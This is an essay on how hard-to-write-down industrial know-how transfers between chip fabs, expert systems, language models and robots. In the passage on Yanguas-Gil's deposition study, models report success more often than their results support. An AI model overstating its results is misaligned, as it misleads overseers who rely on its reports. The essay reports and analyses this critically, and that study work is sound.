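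In *Human capital and learning as a source of sustainable competitive advantage*, Hatch and Dyer (2004) found that chipmakers learned faster when they screened recruits carefully and trained them. Those with high staff turnover did significantly worse than their rivals. Hiring people with experience elsewhere in the industry slowed learning. This fits the idea that much know-how is specific to one company or plant rather than general to chipmaking, and that newcomers have habits to unlearn. But the findings may have other explanations: companies in trouble may hire more outsiders, and people may leave a fab because it is badly run.

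Appleyard and colleagues studied two companies more closely, under the pseudonyms Multiplex Electronics and Supreme Technologies. Multiplex tried to copy everything, much as Intel did. Staff from its production fabs spent six months to a year at the development site, where they helped to increase output before doing the same at their own fabs. Multiplex also compiled a large binder of specifications, including a section on failure patterns for troubleshooting. Each site did part of the processing on more than two hundred test wafers, and Multiplex expected the new fab's yield to be within 1 per cent of the old one's.

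Supreme sent fewer people for shorter visits and gave operator training a low priority. Less than six months before the transfer began, it switched to a receiving fab that used wafers of a different diameter. Its project ran about a year late. The delay arose in the development fab before the transfer, and about 90 per cent of the steps in Supreme's process were new, compared with a more typical 50 to 55 per cent, so it would be unfair to blame the short visits.

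Appleyard and colleagues also explain that engineers had to travel with the documents because the documents often covered a single step and left out the experiments that had failed on the way to the final recipe. Those failures were recorded only in an individual engineer's lab book or memory. Someone at the new fab who saw a familiar-looking fault might therefore try a remedy that a colleague had already ruled out. This part of the know-how seems to be missing from the documents mainly because nobody bothered to add it. A company could record most of it, and a machine that ran the experiments could log the failures as it went.

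Yet they also argue that the skill belongs to organisations and cannot be reduced to what individual employees know. They think a company that hired a rival's best process engineers still couldn't count on reproducing the rival's process. This might be an example of what Collins calls collective knowledge, or each engineer might know only one part of a process with hundreds of operations.

### TSMC in Arizona

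The most closely watched transfer of recent years is that of TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, from Taiwan to Arizona. In 2020 the company announced a fab in Phoenix, initially a $12 billion project, and planned to start production in 2024. The first chipmaking equipment arrived in 2022. In July 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that production would slip to 2025 because Arizona had too few workers with the expertise to install equipment in such a plant. TSMC said it would send experienced technicians from Taiwan. It had also been sending American recruits to Taiwan, where hundreds of engineers trained in its fabs, many for a year or more.

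Arizona's construction unions rejected this explanation. They said local workers had the skills and accused the company of using the delay as an excuse to bring in cheaper labour. The two sides reached an agreement that December. C.C. Wei, who succeeded Liu as chairman, later put much of the blame on regulation, complaining that permits took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. Building in America was also more expensive. According to the Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026), federal support was up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans, which the government finalised only in late 2024.

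The fab nonetheless began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, ahead of the revised date. That October, the head of TSMC's American business reportedly said that the fab's early yields were about four percentage points higher than those of similar plants in Taiwan. In January 2025, Wei said only that the yields were comparable. Both claims come from TSMC, which doesn't publish the underlying figures.

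The first fab was contributing to TSMC's profits by July 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) puts the company's workforce in the state at more than 3,500. At a groundbreaking ceremony in December, Apple's Tim Cook said he expected Arizona to make over 100 million chips for Apple's products during the year, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026). That figure measures output and doesn't show how many chips TSMC had to throw away.

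TSMC's second Arizona fab, which will use a more advanced process, should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027. Wei told investors in October 2026 that this was slightly ahead of the previous schedule, according to *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. TSMC may be getting better at building in Arizona, though strong demand for chips also gives it good reason to hurry.

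It is unclear how much of the original delay was due to tacit knowledge. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee, a journalist, wonders whether the difficulty of moving Taiwanese expertise to America might be the main limit on building more fabs there. He says he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view, and suggests that companies may also rely on Taiwanese staff because they are more willing to work night shifts.

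In 2023, TSMC said it lacked workers with the skills to install equipment at its American fab. The fab had not begun volume production, so its delay can't show that Americans had trouble learning to run the process. A lack of tacit knowledge may still have contributed, because installing these machines is specialised work and people who have done it before are presumably much faster. But permits, labour disputes and construction problems could cause the same delay, and no public figures show how much each contributed.

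The yields are better evidence about running the process, and they suggest that it moved well. But TSMC had chosen a fairly easy process to move. It had made chips with it in Taiwan for about two years, so its engineers had found many of the faults before the American fab started. Taiwan is still well ahead on the newest processes. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* notes that Taiwan began making 2-nanometre chips in volume in late 2025, while a fab TSMC has proposed in Texas wouldn't do so until 2031. Some of that gap may be deliberate, as Taiwan has debated limits on how advanced the company's overseas fabs can be.

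I think the know-how was expensive to transfer but did reach the new plants within about two years of the first equipment arriving, with experienced people travelling in both directions.

 

The experts were still available during all of these moves, so none of them shows what would happen without those experts. Multiplex kept the process running at its original site for at least a year after each transfer for comparison with the new fab, and TSMC's engineers in Phoenix could call colleagues in Taiwan who were running the same process. Before "Copy Exactly!", Intel sometimes took about a year to match the original plant's yields, even with that plant and its staff available. Starting again with only machines and documents, as in Lee's thought experiment about vanished fab workers, would presumably take longer, but the transfer records don't show whether it would take two years or twenty.

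## Machines given only the written knowledge

The people who worked from documents in the laser laboratories and chip plants already knew a great deal, so their results don't show what someone could do with the documents alone. Machines allow a cleaner test because researchers can choose exactly what information to give them. Since the 1980s, researchers have given machines an expert's rules, published chemistry or a written procedure and measured how well they did. Somebody always has to supply eyes, hands or a simulator too, and these often affect the results as much as the text does.

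### Expert systems for locomotives and soup

The builders of an expert system usually get its if-then rules by interviewing a specialist. In the early 1980s General Electric built DELTA, later called CATS-1, to help railway workshops find faults in diesel-electric locomotives. Its rules came mainly from David Smith, a field engineer who had worked at GE for about forty years and was close to retirement. GE had been sending him around the country to advise on locomotives that local mechanics couldn't fix.

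The builders spent months interviewing Smith. They turned his answers into rules, ran the rules on a fault and showed him the result so that he could correct it. One rule was roughly that if the engine is idling, the fuel pressure is below normal and the gauge is working, then the fuel system is faulty. The program prompted the mechanic for readings, found the rules that matched, and displayed drawings and video of the repair.

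According to accounts from the time, the system could handle about half of all faults with around 530 rules, and about 80 per cent with around 1,200. If so, each additional percentage point took about 11 rules up to 50 per cent and about 22 after that. The figures seem to have come from GE itself, and they depend on which faults the company counted.

Campbell Soup built a smaller system a few years later. The company sterilised sealed cans in cookers, which were towers several storeys high. When a cooker broke down, its plants called Aldo Cimino, who had also spent more than forty years with his company. He worked with engineers from Texas Instruments to turn his methods into about 150 rules that ran on a personal computer.

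These systems suggest that an expert can state most of what it takes to diagnose common faults, at least after months of prompting. But a mechanic still did the inspections and repairs, and to use Smith's rule about fuel pressure, the mechanic had to be able to tell whether the gauge was working.

Keeping such rules up to date was often harder than writing them. A new engine part could make old rules wrong, and a new rule could conflict with existing ones in ways that only someone who knew the whole set would notice. The builders tended to move on to other projects, and companies had often picked their expert because he was about to leave. Grandon Gill, a business researcher who tracked down commercial expert systems from the 1980s, reported in 1995 that only about a third were still thriving. The others had usually declined because users hadn't accepted them, their developers had left or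 the company's priorities had changed, and only rarely because the technology had failed. Xerox's expert system for copiers failed at an earlier stage.

### An etching game for engineers and algorithms

Expert systems had the specialist's knowledge but could not run experiments. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) tested the opposite, a machine that could run experiments but had no knowledge of the process. They work for Lam Research, which makes chipmaking equipment, and turned a routine task of its engineers into a game.

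Players had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in a silicon dioxide film with a plasma, an electrically charged gas. They chose 11 settings, including pressure, power, gas flows and temperature. A simulator returned a cross-section image of the hole and six measurements, such as its width at the top and how far it bulged. All six had to be within tolerance. A random recipe had about a 3 in 100,000 chance of meeting the target.

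The score, which the researchers call cost-to-target, was what the search would have cost in a real laboratory:

cost = $1,000 × number of recipes tried + $1,000 × number of batches

Six process engineers played, all with doctorates in the physical sciences. Three had more than seven years' experience and three had less than one. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000. Senior engineers generally spent about half as much as junior ones to make the same progress. Both groups had presumably read much the same plasma physics, so the difference gives a rough idea of what experience adds to written theory, though the groups were small.

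The researchers tested three algorithms against the best engineer's score. All used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial, favouring settings with promising or uncertain predicted results. Each algorithm started with 32 random recipes and then tried one recipe at a time. The researchers ran each algorithm 100 times and stopped any run whose cost passed $105,000. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the engineer. The researchers let one run continue past the limit, and it reached the target at $739,000.

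The scoring was somewhat unfair to the algorithms. An engineer who tested recipes in batches of four, the average in the study, paid $1,250 per recipe, while an algorithm that tested them one at a time paid $2,000. The algorithms also couldn't use the pictures. But neither handicap comes close to explaining a bill seven times the engineer's.

The researchers then tried a strategy they call "human first–computer last". The engineer started the search, then an algorithm took over with the engineer's results and a narrower range for each setting. If the handover came very early, the algorithm usually spent more than the engineer would have alone. At the best of the five handover points, the strongest algorithm reached the target for a median of $52,000, including the engineer's spending. Later handovers cost more because the engineer was paying for fine adjustments that the algorithm could make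 more cheaply. So the engineer's experience helped most in finding the right region, and very little in the last stage.

Within the narrower ranges, a random recipe was about 90 times as likely to succeed as one drawn from the full ranges. The researchers estimated that random guessing inside the narrower ranges would have beaten the engineer's score 13 per cent of the time, while the best algorithm did so 11 per cent of the time when it searched the full ranges. Some of the engineer's advantage could therefore be written down as a short table of minimum and maximum settings, though the engineer may have needed some of the trials to draw up that table.

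The algorithms' defeat doesn't show how valuable tacit knowledge is, because they hadn't been given the written knowledge either, not even a textbook on plasmas. The researchers also deliberately left the drift and variation of real machines out of Lam's simulator so that they could compare the players fairly.

### Adding the textbook

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has absorbed a good deal of published process chemistry. Nobody seems to have entered one in Lam's etching game, but Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, gave two of OpenAI's models a simpler chipmaking job. It was to tune a simulated machine for atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. Each gas stops reacting once it has filled the available sites, so the best dose is just long enough to fill them. If the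 second gas is plentiful, the share of a full layer deposited in *t* seconds is:

share = 1 − e^(−*kt*)

Here *k* is the speed of the reaction. If *k* is 1 per second, a dose of 2 seconds gives 86 per cent of a layer, 3 seconds gives 95 per cent and 5 seconds gives 99 per cent. Each extra second adds much less than the one before, so it is easy to stop the dose too soon.

The models, o3 and GPT-5, got a few sentences about the process and no advice on how to search. They reported success in all but one of 200 runs, but these self-assessments were sometimes too generous. On a slow process, when the starting doses were too short, GPT-5's final settings gave an average of 86 per cent of full growth and o3's gave 92 per cent. When the starting doses were longer, both reached 99 per cent in fewer than half as many trials. Yanguas-Gil found the models' reasoning sound but noted that their own earlier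 choices could mislead them.

The models started with information about what kind of curve to look for, which Lam's algorithms lacked. But the models had only two settings to adjust instead of 11, and the simulator followed the same idealised theory that the textbooks teach.

*VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a messier problem, correcting the masks, or stencils, used to print chips. Light blurs and distorts the tiny patterns printed on a wafer, so engineers distort the mask in advance to compensate. The recipe for doing this has a few dozen lines of general settings, followed by thousands or tens of thousands of lines of local rules for particular shapes. Fixing one shape can spoil another, and the reasons for each rule are scattered among engineers, code and logs, a problem familiar to the builders of expert systems.

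The researchers gave a language model ten attempts to improve each of 20 test layouts, and checked each attempt with commercial lithography software. The initial recipes had an average maximum error of 20.2 nanometres. Bayesian optimisation of the general settings only reduced this to 19.8, and a language model with fixed guidance reached 18.7. The full system reached 10.5. It had process manuals and tools for analysing the layout, and it kept revising notes on what it had learned from its own trials.

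When the researchers froze the notes, the error rose only to about 12.1, so most of the improvement must have come from other parts of the system, probably including the tools that showed the model where each error was. No engineer attempted the same layouts, so the study doesn't measure how much of an engineer's skill the system had captured.

### What chemistry protocols leave out

None of these tasks required a machine to handle physical objects. *TARMAC* (Huang, Pipe and colleagues, 2025) examined physical handling in a university chemistry laboratory, where people do write their procedures down. The laboratory is only an analogue for a mine or a repair shop, but chemists take more care over written instructions than people in most trades do.

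Researchers at the University of York collected 91 videos, totaling 273 minutes, that the university uses to teach undergraduates practical chemistry. Chemists and roboticists divided the videos into 563 actions, such as pouring a liquid or wiping grease onto a joint. The researchers also took brief instructions from the laboratory manual and had a chemist expand them into everything a person would do.

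One written procedure for turning a nitrile into an acid is seven sentences long, while the chemist's version has about forty actions. Most of the additions are mundane, such as putting the stopper in, taking it out and moving the beaker under the tap, but some are not. The procedure says to dry a solution over magnesium sulfate, which absorbs water, but not how much to add. The chemist's version says to add it until the mixture reaches the "snow globe effect", when loose powder swirls instead of clumping.

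Even the longer version leaves out a step. It says to shake the separating funnel and then remove the stopper, but not to release the pressure that can build up inside. Chemists learn early to do this, because otherwise the funnel may spray its contents at them. Any chemist could have written the step down, so this looks like one of Collins's mismatched saliences.

The researchers didn't count how many of the 563 actions were missing from the matching protocols. The count would depend on how finely they divided the work, since lifting a beaker could be one action or five.

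A little under half of the actions were recorded as depending on force. To test whether force mattered, a robot arm with a force sensor carried out several actions. When it pushed a needle through a rubber seal, the force built up and then dropped suddenly as the needle broke through, but camera images from just before and just after looked almost identical. Tightening a clamp screw produced steadily rising torque, while turning a tap produced almost none, although the two movements look much alike. A written instruction could easily tell a robot to stop when the force drops, but a robot without a force sensor couldn't follow it.

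### Planning a machined part

Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who used to machine prototype rocket parts, asked language models for a plan to make a small brass part on a lathe and a milling machine (Karvonen 2025, *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*). The part was long and thin, with two flats and several holes. He considered it routine work for most machinists in a prototype shop.

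Most of the models couldn't describe the part accurately, missing holes and flats or inventing features. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, identifying most of the main features in about one attempt in four. This let Karvonen separate its vision errors from its planning errors, which he couldn't do with the other models.

Gemini's plans were still bad. It would clamp one end of the part in a fixture, machine some features, then turn the fixture to drill a hole in the end that the fixture covered. The plans also ignored the risk that a part more than ten times as long as it is wide would bend or vibrate under the cutting tool. When Karvonen raised this, Gemini suggested supporting the far end, a standard remedy that can make soft, slender brass bow. He thought the answers sounded like "someone who can parrot textbook knowledge but doesn't know what they're talking about".

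Karvonen would have started with a much thicker bar and cut it to its final diameter in one deep pass, so that the uncut metal supported the part. Machinists learn this from mentors, and it contradicts the usual advice to take several light cuts. He blames the models' failures mainly on a lack of data, since machinists don't record every consideration behind a job. That explanation seems right for the deep cut but less convincing for the clamp, because a model doesn't need unrecorded trade knowledge to work out that a fixture will block a hole it covers.

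Karvonen's test covered only one part, and the person who judged the plans had written the reference answer. The models tested date from early 2025 and are several generations old. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which came out days later, reportedly perceived the part better but still produced bad plans. There seems to be no comparable test of 2026 models on a machining plan, so Karvonen's result is weak evidence about what current models can do.

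### Robots with written skill files

By 2026 researchers were letting language models control robots directly. The model reads instructions, writes a program to move the robot, runs it and corrects it when something goes wrong. The robot's policy is therefore ordinary code instead of a trained neural network. Researchers often give the model "skill files", documents that describe how to do a particular job.

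Physical Intelligence, a company that trains robots, is sceptical of instructions. It compares them to telling someone how to play the violin, which is only a starting point for practice, and adds that a robot lacks even the basic skills that the instructions assume. The company sells the alternative, but its second point is fair, because in all of these studies engineers had already given the robot functions for basic jobs such as moving its arm or locating an object.

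Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, used a real robot arm and a fairly small model that ran on one workstation. They wrote six skill files of roughly 180 to 320 lines, with some help from an AI system. Each file recorded a procedure for one object, the measurements behind it and the mistakes made, including checks that had wrongly indicated success. Chip engineers' documents tend to leave out this kind of failure.

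The tasks used children's toys that differed from the ones in the files. For example, the files explained how to put a red cylinder into a round hole, and the robot then had to fit a cube, a triangular prism and a rectangular block. It completed 30 of 45 trials without anyone stepping in: 20 of 25 with stacking cups, 7 of 15 with the shape sorter and 3 of 5 with rings on a rod. A cup task took a few minutes, but one successful sorter trial took more than an hour. The study included no trials without the files, so it can't show how much the files helped.

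In *RoboHarn-Evo*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison, on six simulated tasks such as rearranging and covering blocks. The system practised, and a language model, rather than a human expert, turned the results into notes about which step to do next, when a step was complete and where to hold or place an object. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used files from human experts on five simulated tasks, including plugging in a USB-C connector and routing a cable. Those files included working code as well as instructions, which is more than most manuals offer.

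| Study | Model | Success without the written knowledge | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 42% |
| Bao and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 58% | 83% |
| Bao and colleagues | GPT-6 | 73% | 92% |
| Chen and colleagues, first attempt | Claude Opus 5 | 3% | 45% |

The 3 per cent in the last row may not be directly comparable with the other figures, because it comes from a separate experiment in the same paper that appears to have left out the experts' task files and may have differed in other ways. Still, the gap is very large, and practice closed only part of it. With the most detailed feedback, the model without the experts' files reached 52 per cent. With the files, it reached 74 per cent after two rounds of feedback, and 81 per cent on a setting that gave it less time to reason.

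A program written by people averaged 82 per cent on the same five tasks, just above the best agent. Every model beat that program at routing a cable, where the program succeeded only 47 per cent of the time. But at packing a syringe into a container, the program succeeded 90 per cent of the time and the best model 60 per cent. The ten versions that Chen and colleagues tested all had the same files, but their final scores ranged from 44 to 81 per cent. The weaker models mostly reassembled the code they had received, while those that improved most wrote more of their own.

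Bao and colleagues' study also bears on the old problem of keeping rules up to date. The researchers gave the system evidence from further trials and 40 notes, of which 24 were right, 12 were wrong and four were unverified. With GPT-5.5, the system fixed or disabled 10 of the wrong notes and kept 23 of the right ones, as judged by another language model. If this holds up outside a simulator, software could take over some of the work that companies stopped paying for after the 1980s. It would need new trials to learn from, which are easy to run in simulation but not on a locomotive.

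### Missing text, poor sight and poor control

Better documents would have fixed some of these failures. The ranges in the etching game, the funnel's pressure and the single deep cut in brass are clear examples. In each case, someone knew the answer and could state it in a sentence or two, but it was hard to recognize that the machine needed that information.

Perception errors caused many of the failures with the real arm. In one trial of the shape sorter, the robot mistook the rectangular hole for the square one and kept pushing the cube at it until a safety stop halted it. It measured the clearance nine ways but never checked whether it had the right hole. The skill file could hardly have prevented this mistake, since it already told the robot to identify the hole first. In two other trials, the robot thought a standing prism was lying on its side. Talwar and colleagues had given the robot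 only a simple detector for patches of colour, and they think better vision software might solve the problem.

Other failures came from reasoning, even though the machine had all the facts. Chen and colleagues showed this by giving the same model the same information about a failed attempt in different forms. When the report listed every object's position in the room, the model succeeded 30 per cent of the time. Giving positions relative to the other objects raised this to 40 per cent, although these could be calculated from the first list. Labelling the parts that mattered, such as the ring of a wrench, raised it to 52 per cent.

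The syringe was 150 millimetres long and had to go through a 55-millimetre opening. In 17 of 19 first attempts without the experts' files, the model's program carried or released it flat across the hole. People avoid this without thinking, so they seldom mention it in a manual. But the machine could have deduced from the dimensions that the syringe would not fit flat, so it seems wrong to call the missing step tacit knowledge. Gemini's badly placed clamp is a similar case. The real robot failed with the prism in a different way. In one trial, it spent forty minutes varying either the angle of its wrist or its position, but never both together, which is like correcting the grease but not the clamp in the sapphire experiment.

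Agents built on leading models from March 2026 failed the hard tasks in a construction benchmark. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* hypothesizes that they failed because they explore too little, both physically and in their reasoning. More instructions might help with a particular task, but a machine wouldn't learn from them how to look for something nobody had written down.

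Poor control is harder to judge, because the researchers mostly didn't have the machines control movement directly. Talwar's language model never had to react within a fraction of a second. It called a function that lowered the arm until the force changed, and the engineers' code handled the contact. When the model had to account for the robot's body, it sometimes failed badly, for example by turning the gripper in mid-air and swinging it towards the arm or the table. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports a similar pattern from its own robotics tests. New models improve most consistently when they can call ready-made functions. When they have to control an arm directly, they are beginning to produce useful motions but still rarely complete the whole task.

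## Robots trained by demonstration and practice

Robots can also learn without written instructions, by copying demonstrations and then practising. Operators often record the demonstrations by controlling the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation. These methods could in principle capture know-how that people can't put into words, and researchers have tried them on several industrial jobs.

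### From a recording to a policy

During a demonstration, a computer stores the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the operator's next action, perhaps ten or fifteen times a second. Imitation learning then adjusts the policy to make this number as small as possible:

error = average over all recorded moments of (policy's action − operator's action)²

If the operator moved the gripper 4 millimetres to the left and the policy would have moved it 1 millimetre, that moment adds the squared gap, 9, to the average. Training changes the network slightly to shrink the gap, without using the operator's reason for moving left, and repeats this over many thousands of moments.

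Taking averages causes trouble when there are two good ways to do something. If the operator steered left around a post in half of the demonstrations and right in the other half, the action with the smallest average error goes straight into the post. Many newer policies avoid this with a method called flow matching. Training mixes a recorded action *x* with random noise *n*:

mixture = (1 − *t*)*x* + *tn*

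Here *t* runs from 0 (all action) to 1 (all noise), and the network learns to predict *n* − *x*, the direction from the action to the noise. When the robot is working, the policy starts with pure noise and follows the predicted direction backwards until it reaches an action like those in the demonstrations. The robot then goes left or right, and rarely in between.

### Why small errors compound

A policy that copies an expert almost perfectly can still fail often, because its mistakes take it to places the expert never went. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this could get in 2010. Suppose a job takes *T* steps, and at each step the policy has a probability *ε* of making a mistake while it is in situations like those in the demonstrations. After the first mistake it may be in a situation that no demonstration covered, and in the worst case it gets every later step wrong too.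 A mistake on the first step then spoils *T* steps, a mistake on the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is at most:

*ε*(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) ≈ *εT*²/2

So the worst-case damage grows with the square of the job's length.

A year later, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger. The learner drives, the expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and those answers join the training data, which now includes examples of how to get back on course. If getting back takes at most *u* steps, the expected damage is roughly *uεT*, which grows only in proportion to the job's length.

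A 30-second job with ten decisions a second has 300 steps (*T* = 300). If a policy errs once in 1,000 steps and has no corrections, up to 45 of the 300 steps go wrong on average. For a job twice as long, that limit rises to about 180 of 600 steps, four times as many. With corrections, if each recovery takes five steps, the policy loses about 1.5 steps in the short job and 3 in the long one.

These are worst cases, and real policies often do better. For example, a tapered hole guides a slightly misplaced peg back to the centre. But the better result also assumes that the robot can recover, and no expert can demonstrate recovery from a snapped pin.

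Many policies now also predict a short run of actions, called a chunk, instead of one action at a time. With chunks of ten steps, the 300 decisions become 30, so the robot has fewer chances to drift. But it also reacts more slowly to anything that happens during a chunk.

### Practice with corrections and a success signal

A policy that only imitates will generally be no better than the person it copies. Reinforcement learning can do better, because it trains the policy on results. The simplest score is 1 if the robot finishes the job and 0 if it doesn't. But a single score at the end doesn't reveal which of 300 actions helped, so a second network learns to estimate how promising each action is. Training pulls each estimate, written *Q*, towards this target:

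*Q*(situation, action) = score now + *γ* × *Q*(next situation, next action)

*γ* is slightly less than 1. If it is 0.99, the action that completes the job is worth 1, an action ten steps earlier is worth about 0.90, and one a hundred steps earlier is worth about 0.37. Earlier actions in a successful attempt therefore get some of the credit. Quicker successes also score higher, which is one reason practice can make a robot faster than its teacher.

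A robot moving at random would almost never seat a connector, so it would have no success to learn from. Demonstrations supply the first successes, and a person then watches the robot practise and takes over when it gets stuck. For instance, if a plug slips down beside its socket, the robot has to lift it and start again. Lifting moves the plug away from the goal and earns no reward, so the robot is unlikely to learn to do this alone. The person lifts the plug with a hand controller, the computer stores the movement, and training continues. This fits the sapphire measurements, where contact with an expert seemed mainly to reduce the number of trials needed.

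In recent systems, the success signal can come from a network that learns to tell finished jobs from unfinished ones using camera images that people have labelled. The labellers only need to recognise a finished job, so nobody has to write a test that defines one.

### Connectors, timing belts and espresso

For years, researchers had used demonstrations to teach robots to insert parts, but they usually ran few trials. A review, *Obstacles and Opportunities for Learning from Demonstration in Practical Industrial Assembly* (2023), lists a system by Yan Wang and colleagues that learned to insert parts, including an HDMI plug, from eight demonstrations. The system succeeded in all 20 trials.

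*Robust Multi-Modal Policies for Industrial Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Luo, Sushkov and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger test at Google X and DeepMind. The system, SHIELD, learned to push three kinds of connector into sockets on a standard test board from NIST, the American measurement institute. It learned from demonstrations, practice and occasional corrections, and about ten corrections were usually enough. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations never solved the tasks.

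SHIELD succeeded in 99.8 per cent of 13,096 trials, including some with the socket moved to a new place and turned by 45 degrees. Most of the 27 failures involved the USB plug, whose socket has a loose metal part inside. For comparison, the researchers hired two robotics contractors to automate the same board. The contractors' robot pressed the plug lightly against the board and moved it in a widening spiral until it dropped in. This method worked, but the contractors had to tune it for each connector, and it tolerated much smaller errors in the socket's position than SHIELD did.

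The researchers also raced the robot against people. A second robot held an HDMI socket and moved it at random, and the robot or person had to plug in a cable as fast as possible. After 25 demonstrations and 12 hours of training, the robot succeeded in all 1,637 attempts and took 1,093 milliseconds on average. Two people succeeded in all 33 of their attempts and took 1,041 milliseconds. The people were therefore about 5 per cent faster in this contest, although the researchers conclude that such a system can outperform the human motor system.

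SHIELD did less well with a metal key and lock. Working by feel, it got the key in 92 times out of 100 when the starting error was at most a millimetre and 87 times when the error could reach 5 millimetres. The robot began every trial in all these tests already holding the part, so it never had to pick up a tangled cable or notice a bent plug. Its vision also worked poorly when the lighting or background changed.

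Three years later, *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied much the same method to harder tasks. Its system, HIL-SERL, usually starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises under supervision, and each round of training draws equally on the demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. It learned to assemble parts of a computer motherboard, a car dashboard and an IKEA shelf, and to fit a timing belt, which takes two arms because one must adjust the tensioner while the other handles the belt.

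Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours per task, and the researchers report near-perfect success on almost all tasks. Policies trained only to imitate, using the same amount of human data, succeeded about half as often, and HIL-SERL was 1.8 times as fast as they were. The researchers call its speed superhuman, but the imitation policies used for comparison had copied a person steering a robot arm with a hand controller, which is slow.

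More recent systems still use human corrections. *ReF-HIL* (2026) describes one that starts with 20 demonstrations for each of five real tasks, so the number of demonstrations hasn't changed much. Others use corrections to adjust large models with some general skill already. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises these methods for learning a whole task by trial and error instead of separating its stages, and for not explicitly handling changes in what the cameras see, a weakness SHIELD also had in 2021.

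π*0.6, a large model that Physical Intelligence announced in November 2025, learns from demonstrations, then from corrections, and then from its own attempts. A second network estimates how close the robot is to finishing. Training uses these estimates to label each action as better or worse than expected, and the policy learns to produce the better kind when prompted for it. The company says this method more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. It also says that one robot made espresso for 13 hours, and that others folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These are among the longest runs reported for a learned policy on such fiddly work, but the company chose the tasks and measured the results itself.

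### Car parts at BMW

In most of the experiments so far, research groups chose their own tasks. For *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation*, published in November 2026, researchers from BMW and the robotics company mimic started with work people were doing by hand in car plants (Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026). They watched that work and picked out about 40 jobs that a robot might do. They dropped some that were too heavy, too intricate or out of reach, and recorded 31.

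The recordings total 295.8 hours and cover 55,217 attempts. Operators driving robots produced 218.9 hours. The other 76.8 hours came from people doing the work by hand, wearing gloves with cameras at the wrists and another camera on the chest. Eleven of the 31 jobs appear only in the wearable recordings. These recordings contain no robot actions, so they can't train a policy directly.

The wearable recordings are still useful because they help train the larger component of the model, FLUX-mimic. This component is a video model that learned to predict what happens next, first from millions of hours of general footage and then from the factory recordings. A smaller component turns the video model's internal predictions into robot movements. The idea is that a network that can predict how a foam part will bend already has some of what it needs to handle one.

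The researchers tested FLUX-mimic on four jobs, using a pair of Franka arms with many-jointed hands. They compared it with a simpler policy trained separately for each job and with π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model that they retrained on the same jobs. Each figure is the share of attempts that completed the whole job, out of 18 for the wiring and 20 for each of the other jobs.

| Job | Simpler policy | π0.5 | FLUX-mimic |
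|---|---|---|---|
| Mount a control unit on a bracket | 50% | 0% | 85% |
| Insert a control unit into a fixture | 35% | 30% | 85% |
| Sort foam covers from a bin into slots | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| Clip a cable along a door panel | 56% | 6% | 61% |
| Average | 53% | 28% | 83% |

FLUX-mimic led on the wiring by only one success, 11 to 10. Its lead over π0.5 elsewhere is large, but before the retraining π0.5 had been trained mostly on data from robots with two-finger grippers and on no factory work. On a second pair of arms, fitted with two-finger grippers, the two models tied at 60 per cent over the two jobs tested, so the hands may explain much of the gap.

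The instruction for the wiring was "Clip the black cable into the three white clips on the black panel", which any new employee could write. The robot had to learn from the recordings how to hold the cable and where to press.

The researchers also varied the amount of training data for the foam covers, with 40 attempts at each level. With one hour of demonstrations, FLUX-mimic succeeded 45 per cent of the time, the simpler policy 7.5 per cent and π0.5 2.5 per cent. FLUX-mimic's success rate rose to 77.5 per cent with two hours and 95 per cent with eight, then stayed about the same, at 92.5 per cent, with all 32. With 32 hours, the simpler policy reached 70 per cent and π0.5 reached 82.5 per cent.

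The two-hour result comes from 40 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 88 per cent. More importantly, the two hours include only the demonstrations that trained the robot's movements. The video model had already been trained on all the factory recordings, including those of the foam covers. A plant with a new part would have to film it too, or find out how well the method works without that footage, which the study doesn't test.

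Learning to predict video also helped during the final training. When the researchers removed it from that stage, success with the foam covers fell from 20 out of 20 to 13 out of 20.

All the tests took place in a special cell with even lighting and a plain background. The researchers report no speeds for the robot or for the workers who do these jobs now. A robot that takes three minutes to clip in a cable would be useless on most car assembly lines, however reliable it was.

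### Fitting a window

In the car-part tests, a robot failed if it stayed stuck for 30 seconds. Fitters get stuck all the time, and much of their skill is in getting unstuck. Jin, Wang and colleagues set out to capture that skill in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (September 2026), a study of prefabricated windows. These tend to jam in the opening because the clearance is so small. An installer frees one by pulling back a little, tilting it and pushing again. The researchers argue that nobody can specify in advance how far to pull or tilt, since that depends on how the window got stuck.

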